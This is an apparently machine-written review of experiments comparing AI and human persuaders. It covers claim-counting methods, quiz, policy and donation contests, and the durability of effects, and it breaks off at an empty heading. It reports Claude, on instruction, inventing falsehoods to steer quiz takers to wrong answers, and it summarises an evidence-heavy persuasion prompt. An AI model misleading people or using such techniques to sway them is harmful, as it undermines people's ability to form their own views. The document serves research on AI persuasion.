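# Factual claims in AI and human persuasion: how large the gap is and whether it explains the AI's lead

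## What counts as a factual claim, and how is persuasion measured?

Large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold conversations meant to change a person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that these models are now more persuasive than people, including champion debaters. The models also made far more factual claims in each conversation, which raises the question of whether those claims explain their lead.

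Testing that idea requires counting factual claims and measuring how far someone's view moved. The *persuader* is the human or AI trying to change that view, and the *persuadee* is the person whose view the researchers measure.

### Claims, opinions and questions

A factual claim is a statement that someone could check against evidence, whether or not it is true. "The council spent £2 million on road signs last year" is a factual claim even if the council spent nothing, because someone could check the council's accounts. The opinion "the signs are ugly" and the value judgement "safety should come before the budget" are not factual claims, because no one could check them in this way. A question such as "do you know what those signs cost?" is not a factual claim either, because it asserts nothing.

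In practice, it can be unclear whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) note in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that papers define a "claim" in different ways. In their study, three annotators who knew the field labelled 6,490 sentences from chatbot answers by whether they contained a factual claim. In the first practice round, the annotators' agreement was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

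### A count by hand

Suppose a persuadee objects that a 20 mph limit on her street would only make every trip slower. A human persuader might answer in 50 words:

> "I get that slower roads sound annoying. But my own kids cross that street every single day and it scares me. Carby went down to 20 a couple of years ago and crashes fell. Isn't a slightly longer drive worth it? I think children matter more than saving a minute."

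An AI persuader might answer in 200:

> "That is a fair worry, and nobody wants to crawl around town for no reason. We don't have to guess, because Carby has already tried it. Carby cut the limit on its residential streets from 30 to 20 mph in March 2023. Within two years, yearly injuries on those streets had fallen from 61 to 44, and injuries to children had fallen by a third. The county's traffic survey found that an average drive across town took 40 seconds longer. Ambulance response times did not change. The scheme cost £310,000, most of it for signs, and the council reckons it saves £900,000 a year in hospital and police costs. Support among residents rose from 41% before the change to 63% a year later. Two neighbouring towns, Hexley and Dunmoor, have since copied the scheme. Most of Carby's bus routes still run to their old timetable. There is a trade-off, but a child's safety is surely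 worth more than 40 seconds of anyone's day. You clearly care about this street, so your view carries weight here. What would you want to see before trying a lower limit on it?"

The towns and figures are fictitious, which makes no difference to the count.

The human reply contains two factual claims, that Carby lowered its limit a couple of years ago and that crashes there fell. The remark about the persuader's own children also states a fact, but a strict counter leaves it out because nobody outside the conversation could check it. The rest is sympathy, a question and a value judgement.

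The AI reply contains ten factual claims: the change of limit, the fall in injuries, the fall in injuries to children, the 40-second delay, the unchanged ambulance times, the cost, the estimated savings, the rise in support, the towns that copied the scheme, and the bus timetable.

| | Human reply | AI reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 200 |
| Claim volume (number of factual claims) | 2 | 10 |
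| Claims per 100 words | 4 | 5 |

Claim volume is the number of factual claims in a message or conversation. Here the AI's claim volume is five times the human's. Claims per 100 words differ much less, because the AI makes more claims mostly by writing more. Neither measure captures specificity, which is the degree to which a claim includes figures, names, dates, places or sources. "Crashes fell" and "yearly injuries on those streets had fallen from 61 to 44" are one claim each, but the second is far more specific.

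Published papers use confusing names for these quantities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults, uses "information density" for the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call the same count "claim density". Neither count is divided by the number of words, so by this usage the AI reply above is five times as "dense" as the human one, although it makes only slightly more claims per line.

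### How software counts claims

The *Levers* study produced 668,823 AI messages, too many to count by hand, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues automated the work in two stages.

First, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each message and listed its fact-checkable claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the model, in instructions printed in their supplement, to list all claims "in their most complete form", including any place, date or source. Each claim had to make sense on its own, so the model had to replace a phrase like "the proposal" with the proposal's name. It was also told to leave out obvious statements and common knowledge. It found 466,769 claims, or about 0.7 per message.

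In the second stage, a version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and rated it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), giving a short reason and links to sources. The study counted a claim as accurate if its rating was above 50. Claim volume comes from the first stage alone, so it counts false claims the same as true ones.

To check GPT-4o's counts, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages. The average of the two human counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the accuracy ratings, the correlation was 0.84. In the supplement, one fact-checker's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at 0.69, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o therefore agreed with one fact-checker more closely than the other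 fact-checker did, which is about as much agreement as can be expected when it isn't always clear what counts as a claim.

However, the test was more lenient than the correlation suggests. Correlation doesn't measure whether two sets of counts match, so a method that found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers also picked messages whose claim counts were evenly spread from 0 to 10, and a wide spread tends to raise correlations. Most ordinary messages in the study had counts near the bottom of that range.

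The bigger limitation for comparing humans with AI is that GPT-4o wrote all 198 messages. The check therefore shows that GPT-4o can count claims in its own tidy prose, but not that it does equally well on human chat, which often contains fragments and incomplete references, such as "crashes fell" with no place or period given. If an extractor tends to miss claims in loose writing, it will overstate how many more claims the AI makes than humans do.

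Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues worried that writing style might bias the counts, so they reran their analyses using how strongly persuadees agreed that "I feel like I learned a lot" instead. The results were substantively the same, which makes the link between information and persuasion more credible. But every persuader in the study was an AI, so we can't tell from the rerun whether the counting method undercounts humans' claims.

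### Why counts from different studies do not line up

Two methods of extracting factual claims can produce very different counts from the same text. In *WildClaims*, a study of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to run two published extraction methods on the same 3,000 conversations. One method produced 10.4 claims per conversation and the other 30.3.

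In samples of 100 claims from each method, annotators judged 64 from the larger set to be worth checking and 40 from the smaller, which suggests that the larger total was not padded with trivia such as "cows drink water". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports a similar problem with short biographies, where different methods broke identical texts into different numbers of claims.

Much of the disagreement is about where one claim stops and the next begins. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further to include claims such as "California exists". The *Levers* instructions lean towards keeping claims whole. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results,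 instead calls for the simplest separate claims, and it excludes advice and vague statements about trends.

In the speed-limit example, this choice changes the size of the gap as well as the totals. A coder who splits claims finely would turn the AI's three "from … to" statements into six claims, separate Hexley from Dunmoor, and count the signs apart from the total cost. This would raise the AI's count from ten to fifteen and leave the human's at two, because finer splitting favors the more specific writer. If the coder also excluded vague trends, "crashes fell" might not count, which would leave the human with one. The same two replies can therefore give a ratio of five to one or fifteen to one.

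Comparisons across studies are shaky for this reason and others. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per AI message, nearly three times the *Levers* figure, using the same persuasion prompt and a subset of the same political issues. The paper gives its newer model as the most obvious explanation but notes that this was not a controlled comparison. The *Levers* figure is also an average over many models and eight prompting strategies, only some of which asked for facts. Comparisons are most useful when one extractor, with one set of instructions, extracts claims from both the human and the AI messages in the same contest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this by applying the two-stage method to every persuader's messages.

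### How researchers score a contest

Before the conversation, each persuadee reads a policy statement and responds to three items about it on scales from 0 to 100. In the *Levers* materials, the items cover whether the person opposes or supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" score so that a high number always means agreement, then average the three scores to get the person's attitude score.

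A computer then assigns the persuadee at random to a persuader or to a control conversation, which is a chat with an AI about something harmless. In *Levers* the control topics included dogs, cats and working from home. Afterwards everyone answers the same three items again. The persuasive effect is a simple difference:

**persuasive effect = average attitude afterwards among persuaded people − average attitude afterwards in the control group**

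Persuasion is measured in percentage points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. If the control group averages 52 after its chats about pets, people who talked to a human persuader average 59, and people who talked to an AI average 65, then the human effect is 7 points, the AI effect is 13, and the AI lead, the difference between them, is 6. These effects are changes in average agreement, not shares of people converted, so an effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not change.

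A before-and-after comparison needs a control group because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers for reasons unrelated to any argument. Changes in the control group's answers show how large that drift is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their starting views, their stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the conversations or from chance.

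The starting score is still useful, because adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fit this model:

`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

The statistical model predicts a person's attitude after the conversation ("post") from their attitude before it ("pre"), the policy discussed, the person's group ("group"), and the number of conversations they had already had in the study ("attempt"). It also gives each persuader and each persuadee a separate baseline, because most people took part more than once and conversations involving the same person are not independent. The persuasive effect is the model's estimate for "group", relative to the control conversation.

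### From an effect to its cause

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Claim volume is a possible mediator here, since an AI may move persuadees further by making more factual claims. Showing mediation is harder than showing the effect itself, because researchers can randomly assign persuadees to an AI but can hardly change how many claims a message makes without also changing its length, wording or tone.

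In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's instructions. Telling it to argue from information increased both the number of claims it made and how persuasive it was. But the full instruction also included directions to use analogies, cite expert opinion and head off common misconceptions, any of which could have contributed to the increase in persuasion.

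## Who wins when the human persuaders are paid, selected and trained?

How well people do in a persuasion contest depends partly on how hard they try. Someone who earns a flat fee for chatting with a stranger about the state pension has little reason to think up a second argument when the first one fails. A language model's output doesn't depend on pay. If the humans gain nothing by persuading anyone, the AI will look stronger than it would against motivated people.

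In many early comparisons, human persuaders earned either no reward for success or as little as $0.50 each time, according to *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organization Forethought, reports that a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between humans and language models. If the humans in those studies weren't trying, that result doesn't show how motivated persuaders would compare.

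Two research teams have since tested AI against people whose pay depended on how well they persuaded. The first offered modest bonuses to ordinary people. The second recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers and offered bonuses of £1,000.

### A quiz with money on both sides

Schoenegger and colleagues ran their contest on 10 February 2025, first posted the results that May and revised the paper in 2026. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for online studies, and randomly assigned each person to take a quiz or to be a persuader. One in five quiz takers worked alone, as a control group. Half of the rest chatted with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

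The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a question asking whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts about the following two weeks, such as whether the S&P 500 would rise. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Persuaders saw the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. Each pair then had two to three minutes to talk, and each side had to send at least two messages.

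Both kinds of persuader lied when the task required it. One human told a quiz taker that Charles Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier* and that the ship was named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. On the same question, Claude wrote that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour* and that people confuse it with the *Beagle* because Darwin wrote about beagles.

Everyone earned £5 for taking part. The 50 most persuasive humans earned another £10 each, as did the 75 most accurate quiz takers. Following bad advice could therefore cost a quiz taker money, so quiz takers had a reason to resist persuasion that people answering opinion surveys rarely have.

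The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer that the persuader was arguing for.

| Persuader's task | Compliance with humans | Compliance with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 59.9% | 67.5% | 7.6 |
| Argue for the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 |

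Compliance includes people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway, so it doesn't measure the persuasive effect. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader who said nothing would have had a compliance rate of roughly 70% when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one.

Comparing accuracy with the control group solves this problem. When arguing for right answers, humans raised accuracy by 7.8 points and Claude by 12.2, about one and a half times as much. When arguing for wrong answers, humans lowered it by 7.8 points and Claude by 15.1, about twice as much.

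The evidence for Claude's lead is weaker for true answers than for false ones, partly because many questions were easy, which left truthful persuaders little room to improve on what quiz takers already knew. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, the lead on wrong answers stayed at almost 10 points, but the lead on right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

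The bonuses also probably didn't make the humans try as hard as they could. There were roughly 350 human persuaders, so only about one in seven could win a bonus, and the average persuader could expect about £1.40 from the prize fund on top of the guaranteed £5. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with about 70 for Claude. Most people can type far more than 14 words in two minutes, even if they spend some of that time waiting for a reply. The experiment shows that Claude beat people who had some reason to try, which is a better test than beating people who had none, but it doesn't show how Claude would do against people making their best effort.

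### A weaker model, and a lead that shrank

Not every language model beat the same humans. In a follow-up experiment with 559 new participants, Schoenegger and colleagues replaced Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. On the types of question used in both experiments, compliance was 67.2% with Claude, 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans. The difference between DeepSeek and humans could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead over humans only when arguing for wrong answers, where compliance was 34.7% with DeepSeek and 28.2% with humans.

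The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the human figures come from the first experiment. Because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, a difference of a few points could also reflect different quiz takers. Still, DeepSeek wrote about 51 words per question, more than three times as many as the humans, and the near-tie fits poorly with any simple theory in which the side that writes more wins.

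Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, while compliance with human persuaders stayed flat. On the fitted trend, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point per question, so it led by about four points at the tenth. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was almost gone by the end.

Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust the AI. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question, but when it argued for right answers there was no clear decline. Schoenegger and colleagues also assumed that a quiz taker had probably seen through a false argument if they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance with Claude was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterward. Compliance with human persuaders was 60.0%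 before and 59.1% afterward.

The decline may have had more to do with how the models wrote than with people punishing a lying machine more than a lying person. By the end of the quiz, 91% of Claude's partners had correctly identified it as an AI. But about half of the people with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied no less than those who correctly thought their partner was human. This comparison involved too few people to settle the matter.

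The quiz also made it unusually easy for people to learn to distrust their persuader. The same partner argued for false answers about half the time, and the quiz taker knew that some of those answers were false. A person discussing immigration or the monarchy for 14 minutes gets fewer chances to catch a persuader in a falsehood. People may also be more attached to their political views than to their answer about the name of Darwin's ship, so a quiz can't show whether AI would have the same lead in a political argument.

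### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested political arguments directly and made a much greater effort to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees and involved 295 human persuaders. They first posted the paper in June 2026 and published a revised version in November that changed some of the results.

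The first three experiments used ten statements about UK policy, each of which included an objection to the policy. One was that Britain should remain a monarchy despite the cost to the public and the lack of an elected head of state. Others concerned assisted suicide, immigration, a social media ban for under-16s and a peace deal in which Ukraine would give up territory. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the people being persuaded didn't know whether their partner was human.

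Four groups of humans took part in the main contests. The first group were ordinary Prolific participants, whom the researchers call "random laypeople". The second were the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. A few conversations are a noisy measure of skill, so using several rounds made it less likely that the winners were just lucky. Contestants learned only whether they had advanced, so the tournament gave them practice but didn't tell them which of their arguments had worked.

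The third group were elite debaters who had competed at world championships. They chose their issues by vote and researched them in advance. Each also held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, about an hour and a half in all, to get used to the chat system and the way Prolific participants respond. Choosing the issues let the debaters avoid subjects on which they had little to say, but the AI argued about the same issues and could also use any strong arguments those issues offered.

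The fourth group, in the third experiment, consisted of 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Their job is to persuade strangers to support a cause, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. They received the issues a week ahead.

| Human group | Pay | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Paid Prolific participants | Not selected for skill | about 5 | 8.2 |
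| Tournament winners | Paid Prolific participants, with tiered cash prizes | Came through four rounds of persuasion | about 7 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Cash bonuses of £1,000 | World-championship debaters; chose and researched the issues; about 1.5 hours of practice | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, with tiered cash prizes | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; issues a week ahead | about 7 | 5.9 |

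AI moved persuadees by 12.9 points on average, relative to the control group. Each human effect in the table is that figure minus the AI's lead over that group of human persuaders, rounded to a whole point.

Skill clearly helped. The world-championship debaters led random laypeople by about 3.6 points, which made them roughly three-quarters more persuasive. But the AI led laypeople by 8.2 points, so its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over laypeople.

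The table can't show whether pay, talent or preparation made the difference, because the groups differed in all three. It also gives little reason to rank the canvassers below the debaters, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the canvassers, 4.3 to 7.5 points, includes its 4.6-point lead over the debaters. The canvassers may also have been doing less familiar work than the debaters, since they usually ask people in person to support a charity and here were typing about the pension age.

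Averages could still hide a few people who are better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately. They found that no individual reliably beat the AI, but this doesn't show that the AI was better than every one of them. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or about 50 for each canvasser. With that many, they would probably detect someone who was far better than the AI, but they could easily miss someone who was better by a point or two.

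Some features of the experiments may have unintentionally handicapped the humans. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results didn't get worse, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the AI's lead. In the first two experiments, persuadees were also more likely to drop out if they had a human partner. This could distort the comparison if, for instance, the humans had persuaded the people who left. But only about 5% of persuadees left before giving a final answer, and the AI's lead stayed above zero even under worst-case assumptions about who they were.

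The debaters eventually tied with the AI, but only after further coaching, and only against a version that had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

### Asking for real money

Changing someone's survey answer is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If the AI's strength is supplying information, that strength might not help much when people have to give something up.

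The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Each persuadee had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. They again earned £140 an hour and could win prizes. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in an earlier study of behavior.

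The AI won by a wide margin. People who talked to it gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or almost 15 pence more per person. The first version of the paper reported a lead of 10.8 points.

In the revised paper, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The lead in pence is a better guide than this ratio, because the canvassers' effect was small and hard to measure. In the first version of the paper, that effect was 6.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 12.8. Because the ratio divides by this uncertain effect, its true value could be much larger or smaller than the estimate.

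The first version also reported that the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points more than the canvassers did, and that the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points larger with the AI. Much of the AI's lead therefore came from larger gifts, and less from persuading people who would have given nothing.

Persuadees also rated their persuader on seven tactics that might lead people to donate, such as arousing emotion or helping them make a plan to give. The AI was rated higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. These ratings are weak evidence about what the AI did, because people who have just been persuaded to give may rate everything about the conversation favorably.

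Linch argues that the donation result "overstates its own results substantially", because giving away fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. Between 2016 and 2023, AppcoUK's canvassers raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. In the experiment, people could give at most the £1 bonus they had just received. The stakes were equally small for the AI and the canvassers, so they don't explain why the AI did better. But skills that matter when someone is deciding whether to give £36.50, such as handling worries about the household budget, may have been of little use in the experiment.

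### Several months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees back. People from the first two experiments had held their conversations about ten months earlier, and people from the third about five months earlier. They answered the same three questions about each issue they had discussed.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

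The follow-up is consistent with the AI and human effects decaying at the same rate. If the human effects had shrunk to 15% of their original size, as the AI's did, they would have been about one point, which is very hard to tell apart from zero. The follow-up therefore doesn't establish that the AI's arguments lasted while the humans' disappeared, or that a meaningful AI lead survived.

Donations followed a similar pattern. People from the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then the researchers found no effect on how much they gave.

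Other conversations with AI have had longer-lasting results. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since two months is much shorter than ten. The researchers also hadn't included the September survey in their registered plan, so its results deserve a little less confidence than the main ones.

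### Where the AI's lead might not hold

Among the limits of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuadees were volunteers in a paid survey, and that outside such a survey it is hard to get anyone to spend 14 minutes typing about politics with a stranger. Simon (2026) makes a similar point in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepting that AI can raise more money than seasoned campaigners "at least in an experimental setting" but arguing that getting someone's attention is the harder part. Linch calls the set-ups "quite contrived" and guesses that AI's broader persuasive ability, including building relationships and shaping mass opinion, is still between that of a median person and a median professional.

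These are good reasons to doubt that AI will move public opinion by anything like 12.9 points, but they cast less doubt on whether it beats humans in a conversation, because a human campaigner needs the public's attention just as much.

In both contests, the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. The AI's advantage may not hold against a friend, a doctor or anyone else the persuadee already knows and trusts, and neither contest tested this.

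The chat system may also have held the humans back. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The debaters and canvassers could research an issue for days, but they still had to type every sentence during the conversation. Someone working for a real campaign could paste in prepared answers with figures and sources.

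Finally, every conversation took place in text, where an AI can produce a long message in seconds and a person cannot. That difference would be much smaller in speech, and a human's voice, face and standing might matter more. The evidence for such a benefit is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations.

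## How many factual claims does each side make, and how specific are they?

In the contests over UK policy, the AI persuaders made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the elite debaters made about three. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same software to count both sides' claims, and both sides argued about the same ten issues, so this comparison avoids the main problems with comparing counts from different studies.

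After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching and a second contest, in which they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54%. If that percentage is relative to their starting figure, they went from about 3.0 claims to about 4.6. In the same contest, Constrained AI, which the researchers limited to about the debaters' message length and writing time, made about 12 claims per conversation.

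The AI therefore made about 12 times as many claims as the debaters before coaching and eight times as many afterward. Some of that gap could come from the counting method, because nobody has shown that the software finds claims in human chat as reliably as it does in AI prose. But for undercounting to explain the whole eightfold gap, the software would have to miss seven of every eight claims the coached debaters made, which seems far too many for competitive debaters who argue in complete sentences.

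### Longer messages, with slightly more claims per line

A persuader can make more claims by writing more or by making more claims per word. Dividing the number of claims by the number of words separates the two.

| | AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 4.6 (derived) |
| Words per message | 294 | 51 (target) | 61 (derived) |
| Messages per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
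| Claims per message (derived) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Claims per 100 words (derived) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The AI averaged 294 words per message and 6.5 messages per conversation, or about 1,900 words per conversation, so its 37 claims come to 1.9 per 100 words. The coached debaters wrote about 290 words per conversation, and their 4.6 claims come to 1.6 per 100 words. These rates are approximate, because they combine rounded averages, and the AI's message length comes from the first contest while its number of messages comes from the second. They are accurate enough to show that the AI made more claims mainly because it wrote more. Both rates are well below those of the invented speed-limit replies, which had four or five claims per 100 words.

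Most of the AI's surplus of claims over the coached debaters comes from writing more, and very little comes from making more claims per word. If the debaters had written as much as the AI at their own rate of 1.6 claims per 100 words, they would have made about 30 claims per conversation. If they had written their usual 290 words at the AI's rate, they would have made between five and six.

The AI wrote more than the coached debaters mainly because its messages were longer. They were almost five times as long, and it also sent about 40% more messages.

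The constrained AI wrote about 330 words per conversation, roughly as many as the coached debaters, but made more than twice as many claims. When the researchers cut the AI's text by more than four-fifths, its claims fell by only about two-thirds, so its rate per 100 words nearly doubled. The rest of its text, such as explanation, reassurance and restatement, shrank more than the facts did. Despite making more claims in the same space, the constrained AI persuaded people no better than the debaters did in this contest.

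Coaching moved the debaters slightly in the same direction. Their messages became 19% longer while their number of claims rose by 54%, so unless they also sent many more messages, they were making more claims in the same amount of text.

### Why the AI writes so much more

The simplest cause of the gap is speed. In the first contest, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to produce. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came after a delay of less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would take more than eight and a half minutes, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

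A shortage of facts is a less likely explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters partly because competitive debating trains people to assemble a lot of evidence quickly. They also paid the debaters to research the issues, for about eight hours on average before the first contest and about 16 in total by the second. Split evenly over ten issues, 16 hours is more than an hour and a half on each. After that much reading about the state pension age, a debater surely knows more than five facts about it.

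The debaters also had fewer chances to use what they knew, because their conversations had fewer turns. The wait of about a minute and a half for each reply doesn't explain this. Constrained AI took about 92 seconds per reply, and its conversations still lasted 6.4 turns, almost exactly as many as those with the AI that answered at once. The experiment doesn't show what did shorten the human conversations.

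#### The rules of the chat

The bans on pasting and on typing while waiting for a reply held back humans in particular. No experiment has lifted either ban, but it is possible to estimate roughly how much each might matter.

The typing rule probably has a limited effect. A debater who sent 4.7 messages at 95 seconds each spent about seven and a half minutes writing, or about half of a conversation of the usual 14 minutes. Letting the debater type during the other half could at most double the writing time, which would raise the coached debaters' count from 4.6 claims to about nine. In practice the gain would be smaller, because debaters would struggle to write a reply before the message they are answering arrives.

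Pasting could matter much more. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds, and the earlier calculation suggests that writing AI-length messages at their usual density would bring debaters to about 30 claims. Carefully prepared paragraphs might contain even more claims per word, but they would fit the conversation less well because they can't respond to what the persuadee has just said. A human with a good file would probably make between five and 30 claims, a range too wide to be much help.

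Because of these rules, the eightfold gap is between the AI and people who composed every sentence live. It probably overstates the gap between an AI and a campaign worker with well-organized notes.

Constraining the AI gives a better measure of how much throughput as a whole contributes to the gap. The AI made about 32 more claims per conversation than the coached debaters, and holding it to human length and pace cut that difference to about seven. Roughly three-quarters of the gap therefore depends on how much text the AI can produce. The rest comes partly from the AI's extra turns and partly from its denser writing.

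#### The instruction to use facts

The AI also had instructions to argue from information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the most effective information prompt from the *Levers* study and prints it in full. The prompt tells the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, data points and research findings, to concentrate on what the person is unlikely to know, and to cite specific studies and experts. The human persuaders earned their bonuses for changing minds, however they did it, so a debater who thought a personal story would work better had reason to tell one.

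The coaching tool showed the debaters how the researchers had prompted the AI and what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then made 1.6 more claims per conversation, which wasn't enough to close the gap with the AI.

Models also tend to use facts and reasoning when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models responded to requests for information or advice. The requests came from posts on four Reddit forums, about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. The study compared the models' responses with the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. One of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the persuasive techniques in 7,657 AI turns and 372 human comments.

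When the researchers didn't tell the models to persuade, 68.9% of AI turns contained a logical appeal, compared with 22.6% of human comments. AI turns were also more likely to cite evidence, by 11.2 percentage points. People more often relied on negative emotions and the experience of non-experts. When the researchers did tell the models to be persuasive, the share of AI turns with a logical appeal rose modestly, to 77.4%.

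This suggests that an AI without the information prompt would still argue mostly from reasons and evidence, but it doesn't show how large the gap in claims would be. A logical appeal need not contain a checkable fact, and a long reply has more room than a short one to use any given technique at least once. The Reddit commenters also weren't competing to persuade anyone, and some upvoted comments are jokes.

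How much the models rely on evidence also depends on the subject. In the mental health conversations, they offered less evidence and more comfort, with encouragement in 53.1% of their turns, compared with 19.6% across all subjects. The ten issues in the UK contests all concerned public policy, where statistics are plentiful and seem appropriate. An AI's lead in factual claims might be smaller on personal subjects such as a marriage or a bereavement.

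### How typical are 37 claims?

Other AI persuaders have made far fewer claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made 12,681 claims in 1,500 conversations, an average of 8.5 per conversation, with a median of seven. The average is lower than 37 partly because the conversations were shorter. Persuadees could take at most six turns, and the chatbot sent about four messages on average. But it also made only about two claims per message, while the AI persuaders in the UK contests made almost six.

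The number of claims also varied widely by issue. Across the 60 policies in that study, the total ranged from 69 claims for one issue to 487 for another. With about 25 conversations per issue, that is about three to about 19 claims per conversation. A contest on an issue with few available statistics could therefore produce a much smaller gap than one on an issue with many, even if the persuaders were the same.

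So 37 is not a constant. Still, two claims per message is about twice the coached debaters' rate, so even this chatbot, which wrote much less, seems to have made more claims than expert humans do. The comparison is between two studies with different issues and models, so it is better evidence that the chatbot makes more claims than of how many more.

In the quiz contest between Claude and people competing for small bonuses, the two sides can be compared only on length. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the revised version of the paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, analyzed the style of the chats but did not report how many factual claims they contained. Claude wrote 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, both in about two messages, so nearly all of the difference was in the length of each message.

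The ratio of words is a poor estimate of the ratio of claims here. Claude's 70 words formed about seven sentences of 11 words each, while the humans' 14 words formed about three sentences of five words each. "Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*" is a complete factual claim in five words. A human who wrote only sentences like that could have made nearly half as many claims as Claude with a fifth of the words, while one who wrote "trust me, it's definitely B" would have made one at most. Without a count of claims, the quiz shows that AI writes much more than modestly paid people do, but not how large the gap in claims is.

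### Who is more specific?

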